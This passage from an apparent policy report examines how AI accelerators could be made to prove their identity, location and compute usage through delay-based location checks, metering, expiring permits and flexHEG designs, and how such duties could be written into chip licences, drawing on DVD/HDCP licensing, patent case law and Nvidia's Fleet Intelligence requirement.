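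Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance, whether the delay comes from a congested network, an indirect route or the time the chip takes to compute its signature.

The figure of 200 km per millisecond also depends on an assumption about the signal's route. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that someone could use satellite links or private lines to make a chip look closer than it is. If the condition is meant to work against someone with such equipment, a 10-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

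A quick reply shows that a chip is near the server, but a slow one shows very little about where the chip is, because the owner can always add delay. The easiest way to hide a chip would otherwise be to give it a bad connection, so the licence condition has to require evidence that the chip is somewhere permitted and treat a persistently slow or missing reply as a reason to investigate.

In practice, many servers, usually called landmarks, measure the same chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes a procedure in which the landmarks first ping each other to establish how delay relates to distance in their region. Each landmark near the chip's claimed location then measures the delay to the chip about 20 times and keeps the shortest result, since congestion can only lengthen a delay. The landmarks combine their distance estimates into an area where the chip probably is, and repeat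 the process over hours or days before flagging anything.

Calibration makes the estimates tighter but weaker as proof. Each landmark's delay-to-distance curve is set so that about 95 percent of past measurements fall below it. In the other 5 percent or so, the true distance was greater than the curve allowed. A drafter could reasonably use calibrated estimates to decide which chips to investigate, and the plain speed limit to decide whether a chip's location has been proved.

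The guide cites one study that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and another that achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. In the European study, 100 km was the median error, so up to half of the estimates could have been worse. A requirement for accuracy to 100 km is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how often estimates must be that accurate.

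Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, show how much the precision of a location check depends on where the landmarks are. They first measured a rented machine in Sofia from 30 distant landmarks. The smallest circle they could draw around its possible locations had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test couldn't rule out Reykjavik. They then located a rented Nvidia B200 using 168 landmarks around the world. The nearest received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 km, and the full set placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre. An older V100, which had no landmark so close, was placed within 270 km. As far as anyone knows, the companies renting out these machines weren't trying to falsify the measurements, so the results show how well the method works with honest hosts.

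A dishonest owner could try to copy the private key onto another chip, leave that chip in the permitted country and ship the original elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose to identify the chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key, and report up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. Alpay and Alpay similarly use tiny differences in how quickly each part of a chip reads memory. Their test also reached 100 percent accuracy, but compared only two chips of different models. A smuggler would presumably use two chips of the same model, which are harder to tell apart.

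The method also works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that it can't detect a diversion during shipping or storage. The condition should set a deadline for the first report after delivery and specify what happens when a chip breaks, goes into storage or changes hands.

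### What location reports cost, and how they compare with inspections

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The top of that range is $6.25 a chip for a maker selling two million accelerators a year. IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million, but it assumed a few dozen landmarks. The European and American studies used 80 and 450 landmarks to cover one region each, so Avellar and Grunewald's higher estimate seems more realistic for a worldwide system.

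Researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips as part of an optional fleet-monitoring service.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious about the benefits. It judges methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concludes that only pings and physical inspections are good enough. It expects pings to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, and calls the price of using them "feasible but non-trivial". But it argues that other researchers have given too little attention to the shortcomings of pings.

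Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, described the cost comparison in an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions and estimated how many diverted chips each method would catch per dollar. Inspections didn't outperform pings in any scenario. A simulation can't show how smugglers would respond, but a result that holds across so many assumptions probably doesn't depend on any single one. CSET still wants inspections to follow up on suspicious pings.

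Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in inspections as highly effective. An inspector would name a chip at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby US embassy or trade office. But CSET thinks mail-in inspections aren't secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald note that an owner could move a serial number onto a different chip, so this check also works much better if the chip can sign a challenge when it arrives.

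### Counting the work

A usage report needs a unit, and for AI training the usual one is the number of arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a developer performs such a run on chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40 percent of that speed in practice:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

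On 100,000 chips, this takes 694 hours, or about 29 days. Each chip does 10²¹ operations.

Now suppose the developer divides the run among ten data centres with 10,000 chips each. Each site does 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold. Someone who checks each site's reports separately will see nothing unusual. They can find the run's total by adding the ten sites together, but only if every report identifies its chip and they know who controls that chip.

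Even an accurate total doesn't show that a single large run took place. The same 100,000 chips could have spent the month answering chatbot users or training a hundred smaller models, and their counters would look the same. To tell these apart, the reports must also show which chips were working together. This is hard because developers can now train models on clusters that communicate rarely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model whose scattered training sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. If meters recorded only the fast links between accelerators, these sites would look like unrelated clusters.

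The information a meter needs depends on how someone might split the work:

| How the developer splits the run | What the reports need to include |
|---|---|
| Across several sites | The chip's identity and its total operations, matched to a register of who controls each chip |
| Across several months | Dated totals from a counter that the owner can't reset |
| Across several cloud companies | The customer's identity, in a form that lets someone combine the companies' reports |
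| Across clusters that rarely synchronise | Traffic through ordinary network cards, and periodic fingerprints of the model being trained |

The model fingerprint is a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If two sites have the same hash after they synchronise, they are almost certainly training the same model. Someone could evade this check by slightly changing one weight at each site, which would produce completely different hashes. In a stronger proposal, the chip saves hashes throughout training, so that an inspector can later rerun a sample of the steps and check that they lead from one saved version of the model to the next. Nobody has yet developed a version that is both provably secure and efficient.

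A licence condition could require only an upper limit on how much computing an owner did, which is easier to establish. If an owner's chips performed a total of 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, the owner could not have carried out a run of 10²⁶ operations alone that year. These totals reveal little about customers' work. They can't prove that a large run took place, but they can narrow the search to the few owners with enough computing power to have done one.

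The drafter also has to say what counts as an operation. Accelerators can typically do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a report should list each number format separately. O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for counting clock cycles instead, because they are easy to track and harder to tamper with. But a chip's clock keeps running while the chip waits for data. In the example above, assuming that the chips ran at full speed would give 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, two and a half times the true figure. This method is acceptable for an upper limit, but it could falsely suggest that a smaller run had crossed the threshold.

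The cheapest meter would use the performance counters already on the chip. Engineers designed these to find faults, and the firmware can access them, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. It suggests using them at first where owners cooperate, and building a separate, better-protected meter into later chips.

### Permits that run out

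A renewable operating permit limits how much work a chip can do. Once the meter has counted the permitted amount, the chip slows down or stops. The issuer signs the permit, and the chip checks the signature with a public key stored in memory that nobody can alter. Each permit names the chip it is for, so the owner can't use it on two chips. Each also has a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it accepted, so the owner can't reuse old permits.

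In the 29-day run, a permit for 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations would last each chip about a week. Short permits let the issuer react quickly, but if the issuer's systems failed, 100,000 chips could stop within days. One proposal would let a chip with an expired permit continue at 1 percent of normal performance. Intel already sells a milder kind of permit through Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock extra features on processors they own.

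Chip makers would also find permits harder to justify to customers than the reports in the example condition. They would have to explain why someone else can switch off a customer's data centre, whereas a reporting duty requires them to explain who receives the data.

### How soon makers could build it

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms, from cloud billing records to off-switches, on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. It reviews research from 2022 to 2026 and rates the most advanced documented version of each mechanism, taking the more cautious rating where sources disagree. The paper didn't test any hardware, so its ratings depend on what others have published.

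Software-based location checks and attestation that builds on the security features of existing chips are classed as near-term. On-chip metering and permits need research and development, as do versions of attestation and location checks that could resist a government with the chip in its laboratory. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the full hardware, and another four years to get it into enough data centres.

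A drafter could require identity and location reports fairly soon, perhaps through a firmware update, and phase in protected usage meters with a later generation of chips. Requiring all three at once would delay the identity and location reports, which are easier, for years.

The most ambitious designs are flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that sits between the accelerator and the outside world, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Because the processor can see instructions and data going in and out, it can check claims about the workload itself. Guarantee processors on different chips can also combine their records. A developer could then prove that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations without revealing the exact figure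 or anything else about the model, which would solve much of the problem of split workloads.

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. In one version, it blocks the accelerator unless it installs a firmware update every three months or so. For reporting alone, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough for the enclosure to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could open large numbers of chips without an inspector noticing. An enclosure that disables the chip when someone breaks in is necessary only if the system has to control future use.

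Choosing where to put the guarantee processor involves a trade-off between security and speed of deployment. On the accelerator itself, it can best monitor the work and is hardest to remove. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding the parts to existing accelerators would be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a version that only verifies location would take one to two years to develop, and a year to manufacture and fit.

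Petrie and Aarne favour putting the added processor on the network card, because a company other than the accelerator's maker can supply the card and traffic to other servers has to pass through it. A server's control module, the type of part Axiado is to supply for Arm's server platform, would be even easier to replace. But accelerator data doesn't normally pass through the module, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

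FlexHEGs remain mostly a proposal. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, a much simpler task than checking what a large cluster is doing. They aim for an added cost of 1 to 2 percent in typical scenarios, or 5 percent if regulations require the system. Even 1 percent would add $300 to a $30,000 accelerator, thirty times the cost assumed for the example condition, so the licensed technology would have to be correspondingly harder to replace.

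### Naming a design or naming a result

The condition could require a specific design, such as "the chip must contain Caliptra and answer SPDM challenges". It could instead require a result, such as "the chip must allow an outsider to verify its location", and let each maker decide how to achieve it.

A design rule is easy to test, since a laboratory only has to look for the named parts. But a maker can include every named part and still produce a useless report. For example, a chip could contain Caliptra and use it to sign a false location supplied by the host CPU. A design rule also goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that when cryptography is built into a chip's circuits, replacing a broken method means replacing the chip. If the condition named one signature method and someone broke it, every maker that had followed the rule would be using the broken method.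 Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that no single method of locating chips works best everywhere.

The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act shows how a rule that specifies a result can go wrong. According to Rehman, it requires "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", but only "to the maximum extent practicable". A laboratory can't test for "reliable", and companies will disagree about what is practicable.

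Rehman also objects that the Act accepts "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random, which gives cheaters time to prepare. Inspectors can be fooled even in person. According to a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, people connected with the server maker Super Micro shipped real servers to China and set out non-working replicas, with copied serial-number stickers, for the inspectors.

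CSET recommends starting with a flexible rule, so that companies can try different methods, and letting the US government require particular ones after a testing period. A government can change its rules later, but a licensor would have to write both stages into the licence at the start.

A better option for a licence is to name results that a laboratory can measure, and to fix the format of the messages so that everyone can read them. The maker can't promise to locate a chip to within 100 km, because that depends on landmarks and networks it doesn't control. It can promise how much delay the chip itself adds. The figures below are illustrative:

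| Part of the condition | Too vague to test | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "The chip has a secure key" | The chip creates its own private key and signs a fresh random number together with a record of its firmware. The host CPU can't produce a valid reply without the chip. |
| Location | "The chip reports its location" | The chip returns a signed reply within 1 millisecond of receiving a challenge, in 99 of 100 trials. |
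| Usage | "The chip reports heavy use" | The chip reports monthly operations in each number format, within 5 percent of the true figure for a set of known workloads. Cutting the power doesn't reset the count. |
| Updates | "The chip stays secure" | The maker can replace the signature method through a firmware update, and the chip refuses older firmware. |

The condition could also name one complete design, perhaps built on Caliptra and SPDM, that a laboratory would accept with less testing. Small companies could use it to avoid the cost of developing their own, while Nvidia or Google could submit a different design and prove that it meets the same figures. The laboratory would still have to run the location and usage tests on each finished chip, since a maker can connect a sound root of trust to a faulty meter.

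## Writing the condition into a licence

In the 1990s, film studios similarly wanted every DVD player to prevent copying, but they didn't make the players, and manufacturers had no reason of their own to add a feature their customers disliked. So the studios scrambled the discs. A player needed secret keys to unscramble a film, and a manufacturer could get those keys only by signing a licence that dictated how the player had to work.

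### The DVD and HDCP licences

Matsushita and Toshiba developed the DVD system, called the Content Scramble System (CSS). The DVD Copy Control Association, a nonprofit trade body, licenses it to the rest of the industry. Under the association's *CSS License Agreement*, a manufacturer pays no royalty but has to follow the rules.

The agreement sorts products by how well they protect the film. A manufacturer can sell a finished player to anyone if the player releases the film only through approved outputs. Less protected parts can go only to companies that have signed a licence themselves, and the DVD Copy Control Association's *Content Scramble System (CSS)* page puts DVD chips in this group. Each company that buys the parts is therefore bound by a licence, until one of them builds a complete, protected product. A licence condition for AI accelerators needs a similar rule, because the company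 that takes the licence often sells its chips to another company that builds the server.

The CSS agreement also requires manufacturers to keep track of buyers. Manufacturers may sell special players to airlines, cruise ships and hotels, but they must bind each buyer by contract to use the players only in such places. They must also keep separate sales records and give the licensor each buyer's name and address on request.

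Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) is probably the best public model for a safety-feature condition. HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection), which Intel developed, protects the connection between a player or computer and a screen. The player encrypts the picture and sends it only to a screen that proves it holds valid keys. The licence's compliance rules cover what a product may do. For example, a television may not copy a decrypted film or send it to an unprotected output. Its robustness rules cover how hard the protection must be to defeat, based on the attacker's tools. Screwdrivers, soldering irons and ordinary debugging software must not be enough, and someone with professional equipment should succeed only "with difficulty".

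A licence condition for accelerators needs both kinds of rule, since a chip could report correctly in the laboratory and still let its owner disable the reporting by cutting a wire. But HDCP's level of robustness would be too low, because a smuggler who handles $30,000 chips can afford professional equipment.

The main terms are:

| Subject | HDCP term |
|---|---|
| Fees | $15,000 a year, plus $15,000 for a million sets of device keys |
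| Testing | The manufacturer tests its own product before release |
| Inspection | The licensor may buy products on the open market, and ask for a sample and the service manual |
| Changes to the rules | 12 months' notice for compliance and robustness rules, 18 months for the technical specification |
| Damages for leaking secrets | $1 million |
| Damages for breaking compliance or robustness rules | The manufacturer's profits on the products, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $8 million |
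| Termination | If the manufacturer doesn't correct a serious breach within 30 days of notice |

At these prices, a large manufacturer pays 1.5 cents a device for its keys. The damages are also small for an AI chip maker. The maker in the earlier example, which sells two million accelerators a year, would spend $20 million a year meeting the example condition. Damages are capped at $8 million, so it would save money by breaching the agreement and paying them. The agreement also counts a series of related events as a single breach.

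Testing is also a weak way to enforce a licence. Digital Content Protection's *A Note about Licensing and Compliance* warns that a product can pass compliance testing and still break the agreement, because the test doesn't determine whether it meets the compliance and robustness rules. Film companies can ask an independent expert to examine a product they suspect of breaking the rules, but the manufacturer may refuse.

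The licensor can also revoke a device's keys by adding the device's identifier to a list that film companies distribute with their films. Players then stop sending protected films to that device. The licensor can do this only if someone has cloned the keys, the keys have leaked, or a court or government authority such as the US National Security Agency has ordered it. It can't revoke keys merely because a manufacturer's design breaks the rules. The manufacturer gets 15 business days' notice and can demand arbitration, where the side that wants revocation has to prove its case. If the licensor makes a mistake, it owes the manufacturer at most one year's fee of $15,000, regardless of how many devices are affected.

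Revocation could be much milder for an accelerator that only reports. Whoever receives the reports would stop trusting the key and ask the owner to explain, while the chip continued to work.

Two other terms in the HDCP licence are useful to a drafter. Film companies can ask a court to stop a manufacturer's breach even if the licensor does nothing. A similar right for whoever receives the location reports would help if a licensor such as Arm were reluctant to sue its largest customers. The licensor can also change the rules on its own if the change doesn't materially increase the cost or complexity of the system. Arm couldn't use a clause like that to add location reporting to a licence that had never mentioned it.

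However, manufacturers could not use HDCP's own keys for the reports. HDCP's privacy clause forbids them to use the system to collect information about people or devices, which the example condition requires.

### Adoption, leaks and lawsuits

Practically every DVD player uses CSS and every modern television supports HDCP, but keeping the systems' secrets was much harder than getting them adopted. In 1999 programmers extracted a key from a software DVD player that hadn't hidden it properly, and published a program called DeCSS that unscrambled discs. The licensing body sued people who posted it, and John J. Hoy gave the court copies of DeCSS files from that October (*Reply Decl. of John J. Hoy*). CSS keys were only 40 bits long, so programmers soon learned to break the scrambling without a stolen key.

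HDCP had a different weakness. Its licensor generated every device's keys from one master key, and researchers showed in 2001 that someone with the keys from about 40 devices could work out the master key. Someone published it in 2010. Revoking keys no longer helped, because anyone could generate new ones that looked valid. Version 2 of HDCP uses different cryptography.

A licence condition for accelerators can avoid a master secret by requiring each chip to create its own key. A leak would also do less damage than in film copy protection, where one unprotected copy can spread to millions of people. A thief who steals one accelerator's key can falsify only that accelerator's reports. A design flaw shared by every chip of the same model would be far more serious.

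The bigger difference is that a DVD player is useless for watching films without keys, while an accelerator does arithmetic just as well without a reporting key. Encryption gave manufacturers a reason to sign the DVD licence and comply with it. For accelerators, most of that incentive has to come from the contract. The closest technical equivalent would be a link chiplet that didn't carry data for any accelerator that couldn't sign a challenge, but that goes beyond the reporting in the example condition.

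Even with encryption, licensees disputed what the contract allowed. Kaleidescape, which had a CSS licence, sold home servers that copied DVDs to a hard disk. The DVD Copy Control Association, the licensing body, sued in 2004 and lost at trial in 2007 because the judge decided that the document with the relevant technical rules wasn't part of the contract. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2009, but the dispute continued until a settlement, announced in the association's *Judge Approves Agreement Ending Litigation with Kaleidescape* (2014). A licence should therefore attach its technical specification and identify it by title and version.

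Courts can also act faster. RealNetworks sued in September 2008 for a declaration that its DVD-copying software didn't breach its licence. Less than a year later, the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily barred the company from selling the software (*Memorandum & Order*, 2009).

Licensors have enforced such agreements against chip makers as well. Availink sold HDMI chips to companies that hadn't joined the HDMI licensing scheme, and argued that it owed no royalties on those chips. According to HDMI LA, which runs the scheme, the court disagreed, and Availink accepted a $14 million judgment and signed a new agreement.

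### Ethical limits on gene-editing patents

The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, has put safety terms into patent licences. It owns important patents on CRISPR, a method of editing genes. When it licensed them to the seed company Monsanto in 2016, it excluded three uses: gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population; seeds that grow into sterile plants, which force farmers to buy new seed every year; and tobacco for human use. Its licence to the medical company Editas excludes editing human embryos or reproductive cells.

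These terms are easier to write and defend than the example condition because they only exclude certain uses from the licence. The licensee doesn't have to build anything or report to anyone. If it develops a gene drive anyway, it is using the patent without permission, and Broad can sue for infringement.

Such terms don't bind someone who never sought a licence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had no licence for Broad to revoke. The Chinese authorities eventually stopped him and imprisoned him under Chinese law. The restrictions will also end when the patents expire in the 2030s, though a gene drive could be just as dangerous then.

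The example condition can still use Broad's method. The licence can cover only accelerators that have the reporting feature, rather than relying just on the chip maker's promise to include it. Digital Content Protection takes this approach with HDCP, treating the manufacture and sale of a product that breaks its rules as unauthorised.

### What patent law allows

The US Supreme Court accepted this kind of limit, called a field-of-use restriction, in *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938). A manufacturer had a licence to make amplifiers for home use, but it knowingly sold some for use in cinemas. The Court held that both the manufacturer and the buyer, who also knew of the limit, had infringed the patents.

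Under the doctrine of exhaustion, an authorised sale of a product ends the patent owner's rights in that item. In *Quanta v. LG* (2008), LG had licensed patents to Intel, which sold chips to the computer maker Quanta. LG argued that Quanta needed its own licence to combine those chips with other companies' parts. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Intel's licence let it sell chips to buyers who would combine them in this way. A separate agreement required Intel to warn its customers that LG's licence didn't cover such combinations, but the warning made no difference to the patent claim.

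*Impression v. Lexmark* (2017) went further. Lexmark sold discounted printer cartridges to customers who agreed to use them only once. Another company, Impression, obtained the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. The Court held that Lexmark's first sale of a cartridge, in the US or abroad, ended its patent rights in that cartridge, whatever the customer had agreed to. Lexmark could sue only the customers who had broken their contracts.

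Suppose Arm's licence covers only accelerators with the reporting feature. If a maker sells accelerators without it, the sale is unauthorised, so Arm can sue the maker for infringement and possibly the buyer too. If the maker includes the feature and a data centre later blocks the reports, Arm can't sue for infringement, because the sale was authorised. Only a contract can oblige the data centre to leave the feature connected, and a contract normally binds only the companies that sign it.

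Chip makers have more control over their software than over the chips they sell, because companies usually license software instead of selling it. Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers, for example, prohibits most use in data centres, even though the customer owns the card. A chip maker could offer firmware updates only to owners whose chips keep reporting.

The American doctrine of patent misuse also stops an owner from using a patent to gain control over something the patent doesn't cover. In *Morton Salt v. Suppiger* (1942), the owner of a patented machine that dispensed salt tablets required users to buy its salt. The Supreme Court refused to let it enforce the patent, even against a competitor who had signed no agreement with it. Congress has since narrowed the rule, so requiring a customer to buy a separate product is misuse only if the patent owner has market power.

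A reporting duty would probably pass this test, because the chip maker doesn't have to buy anything from the owner. The risk would be much greater if Arm required licensees to use Arm's own security block, which is another reason to let makers choose their own design.

### Licences that companies have already signed

Arm's dispute with Qualcomm shows how well an older licence can protect a company when the owner wants different terms.

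Nuvia, a start-up that designed Arm-compatible processors, had an architecture licence with higher royalties than Qualcomm's. Qualcomm bought Nuvia in 2021 for $1.4 billion and continued developing its designs under Qualcomm's own licence. Arm argued that this required its consent. In 2022 Arm ended Nuvia's licence, demanded that Qualcomm destroy the designs, and sued.

In December 2024 a jury found that Qualcomm's own licence covered the processors and that Qualcomm hadn't breached Nuvia's licence. The jury couldn't agree on whether Nuvia had breached it, but the judge ruled in Nuvia's favour in September 2025, and Arm said it would appeal. Qualcomm then won the October 2026 verdict in its separate case against Arm, but only $2 in damages. A company can evidently prove a breach of an architecture licence and still receive almost nothing unless the contract fixes the damages in advance.

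Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that Qualcomm had also complained to the European Commission, the US Federal Trade Commission and South Korea's Fair Trade Commission that Arm was restricting access to technology it had licensed openly for more than twenty years. Arm denied wrongdoing. Korean officials inspected Arm's Seoul office in November 2025, and the US investigation became public in May 2026. If Arm imposed a reporting duty now, its licensees would probably add it to their complaints.

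The Nuvia case also suggests a way around the example condition. Suppose a start-up accepts the condition in 2027, and in 2029 a larger company with an older, unrestricted licence buys it. The buyer could try to sell the start-up's accelerators under its own licence, without the reporting feature. The HDCP agreement requires the buyer of a licensee to accept the licence in writing, and an accelerator licence should include the same requirement. But this might not be enough if the buyer's old licence already covers the product.

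The owner could offer existing licensees a lower royalty in return for accepting the condition, instead of waiting to attach it to a new version of its technology.

### A draft of the example condition

The text below turns the example condition into contract terms. "Owner" means the company that owns the licensed technology, and "Maker" means the chip maker. The figures are illustrative.

1. **Scope.** This licence covers a Data-Centre Accelerator only if its model has passed the test in clause 3. A Data-Centre Accelerator is a chip package that the Maker sells for use in data centres, that can perform at least 3 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, and that contains the licensed technology or comes in a system that contains it.
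2. **Feature.** Each unit must create its own private key, answer location challenges and report its usage, as Schedule A, version 1.0, requires. The Maker may use any design that meets Schedule A. Reports go only to the independent recipient named in Schedule B.
3. **Test.** An independent laboratory tests finished chips against Schedule A. If it has not decided within 60 days, the Maker may sell the model until it does. The Owner's own accelerators must pass the same test.
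4. **Customers.** The Maker must require each buyer, by contract, to keep the feature connected and to impose the same duty on anyone who buys the unit from it.
5. **Audit.** The Maker must keep a record of each unit's public key and first buyer for seven years. Once a year, an independent auditor may inspect these records and test units bought on the open market. The auditor may tell the Owner only whether the Maker has complied.
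6. **Updates.** The Owner may change Schedule A on 18 months' notice, for models that the Maker first sells after that period. A change may not add a new kind of report or raise the Maker's costs by more than $2 a unit. The Maker must correct security flaws in units already sold within 90 days of learning of them, if a firmware update can do so.
7. **Remedy.** If the Maker sells units that do not meet Schedule A, it has 90 days after notice to correct them. It must pay $100 for each unit it does not correct, into a fund that pays for testing. Nobody may use the feature to disable a unit.
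8. **End date.** This condition ends after ten years, when the last licensed patent expires, or when a law requires equivalent reports, whichever happens first.

The scope clause makes the test a limit on the licence, so a maker that sells untested accelerators infringes the owner's patents as well as breaking a promise. A speed threshold of 10¹⁵ of these operations a second would just miss an Nvidia H100, which performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴. The clause's lower threshold covers both the H100 and the older A100. Some gaming cards are about as fast as an A100, so the clause also depends on whether the maker sells the product for data centres, which leaves a loophole for companies that buy gaming cards in bulk. Measuring the whole package stops a maker from avoiding the clause by dividing an accelerator into slower chiplets.

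Schedule A would contain the measurable requirements from the previous section, such as a signed reply within 1 millisecond, with a later start date for protected usage meters. Because the updates clause forbids new kinds of report, the first version has to include everything the condition will eventually require. This restriction is inconvenient for the drafter, but few companies would sign a licence that let a possible competitor demand more of their data every year.

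The 60-day limit in the test clause protects makers from laboratory delays, but sometimes lets a faulty model onto the market. The sentence about the owner's own accelerators would matter in an NVLink licence but not in Arm's, because Arm's data-centre chip is a host processor, not an accelerator.

Exhaustion makes the customer clause necessary, but it is also the weakest part of the draft. The maker can sue its own buyer, but after two or three resales it may not know who has the chip. The audit records help because they list every unit that should be reporting. If no reports have arrived under a public key for months, the recipient at least knows which company first bought the chip. HDCP's audit clause is narrower, covering only payments and sales of components.

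The remedy has to cost the maker more, on average, than it saves by cheating. If leaving out the feature saves $10 a chip and the auditor catches one violation in five, a $100 payment for each chip caught costs the maker an average of $20 a chip. A $40 payment would cost an average of only $8, so the maker would still save money by cheating.

American courts enforce damages fixed in advance if they are a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if they are a penalty. This is a problem because a missing location report costs Arm or Nvidia almost nothing. The HDCP agreement includes a statement that certain losses would be impossible to estimate, and an accelerator licence could include a similar one. A rebate might be safer. The owner could set the royalty $100 higher and return the $100 for each conforming accelerator, so a maker that left out the feature would pay the full royalty.

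The end date partly reflects *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), in which the Supreme Court confirmed that a patent owner can't collect royalties for using an invention after the patent expires. A $100 charge that continued after the patents expired could look like a royalty, though a duty to report isn't one.

### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies

The nearest existing equivalent is a term Nvidia is imposing on its customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia sells each year.

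Fleet Intelligence collects operating data from the customer's servers. When Nvidia presented the service in December 2025, it listed power use, utilisation, memory bandwidth, temperature, errors and software configuration. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the service judges location partly from communication delays. The service is free, and Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that it is available as an open-source project and uses cryptography to check the integrity of GPUs. The service therefore provides something close to the identity and location reports in the example condition. Its utilisation figures are less useful as a usage report, because they are meant to help customers manage their own equipment, not to stay reliable when an owner wants to hide a training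 run.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but it may not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a narrow strait.

The requirement doesn't apply to American neoclouds, and Nvidia's announcement doesn't mention large general-purpose cloud companies or businesses that buy chips for their own use. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which contract would contain it, or what would happen to a company that refused. One clue is that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Nvidia will also continue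 to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia acted under heavy political pressure. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive was due to face Congress, and that Bloomberg saw it as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Export rules also give customers a reason to accept the software. The Commerce Department had just begun to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval.

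A supply term like Nvidia's differs from a term in an architecture or link licence in several ways:

| | Nvidia's supply term | Architecture or link licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The company that operates the chips | The company that designs them |
| Chips it can cover | Nvidia's own | Those of every licensee |
| What the owner can withhold | Future chips, partner status or support | The right to use the technology in new designs |
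| Time to take effect | Possibly months, on chips that support the software | Usually years, if the feature needs new hardware |
| Easiest way to avoid it | Buy the chips from someone who resells them | Design a chip without the licensed technology |

The supply term is much easier to introduce. Nvidia already makes the GPUs, controls their firmware and writes the monitoring software, so the customer only has to install the software and let it communicate. An architecture or link licence could cover accelerators that Nvidia doesn't make, but it needs a customer clause to get the same cooperation from the data centre's operator.

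Nvidia could eventually use both by adding the example condition to its NVLink Fusion licence. So far, it has announced a reporting duty only for foreign neoclouds. It would have to extend that duty to its other customers before it could fairly ask licensees to report on every accelerator they sell.

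## Writing the condition into an industry standard

Arm or Nvidia could put a safety-feature condition into its own licence without anyone else's vote, but a standards body needs the votes of companies that would have to meet the condition. The advantage of a standard is that the condition would cover everyone who follows it, including Nvidia, whereas a condition in an NVLink Fusion licence would not cover Nvidia's own GPUs.

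Standards are voluntary, however. Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that private standards are the most promising realistic way to govern AI, but they count voluntariness as one of the drawbacks. The drafter therefore has to work out what a chip maker would lose by ignoring the clause.

### From proposal to certification mark

Standards bodies have different rules on who takes part, who votes and what patent owners must promise. The IEEE, which writes the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, is a useful example because Ethernet is becoming a serious option for linking accelerators.

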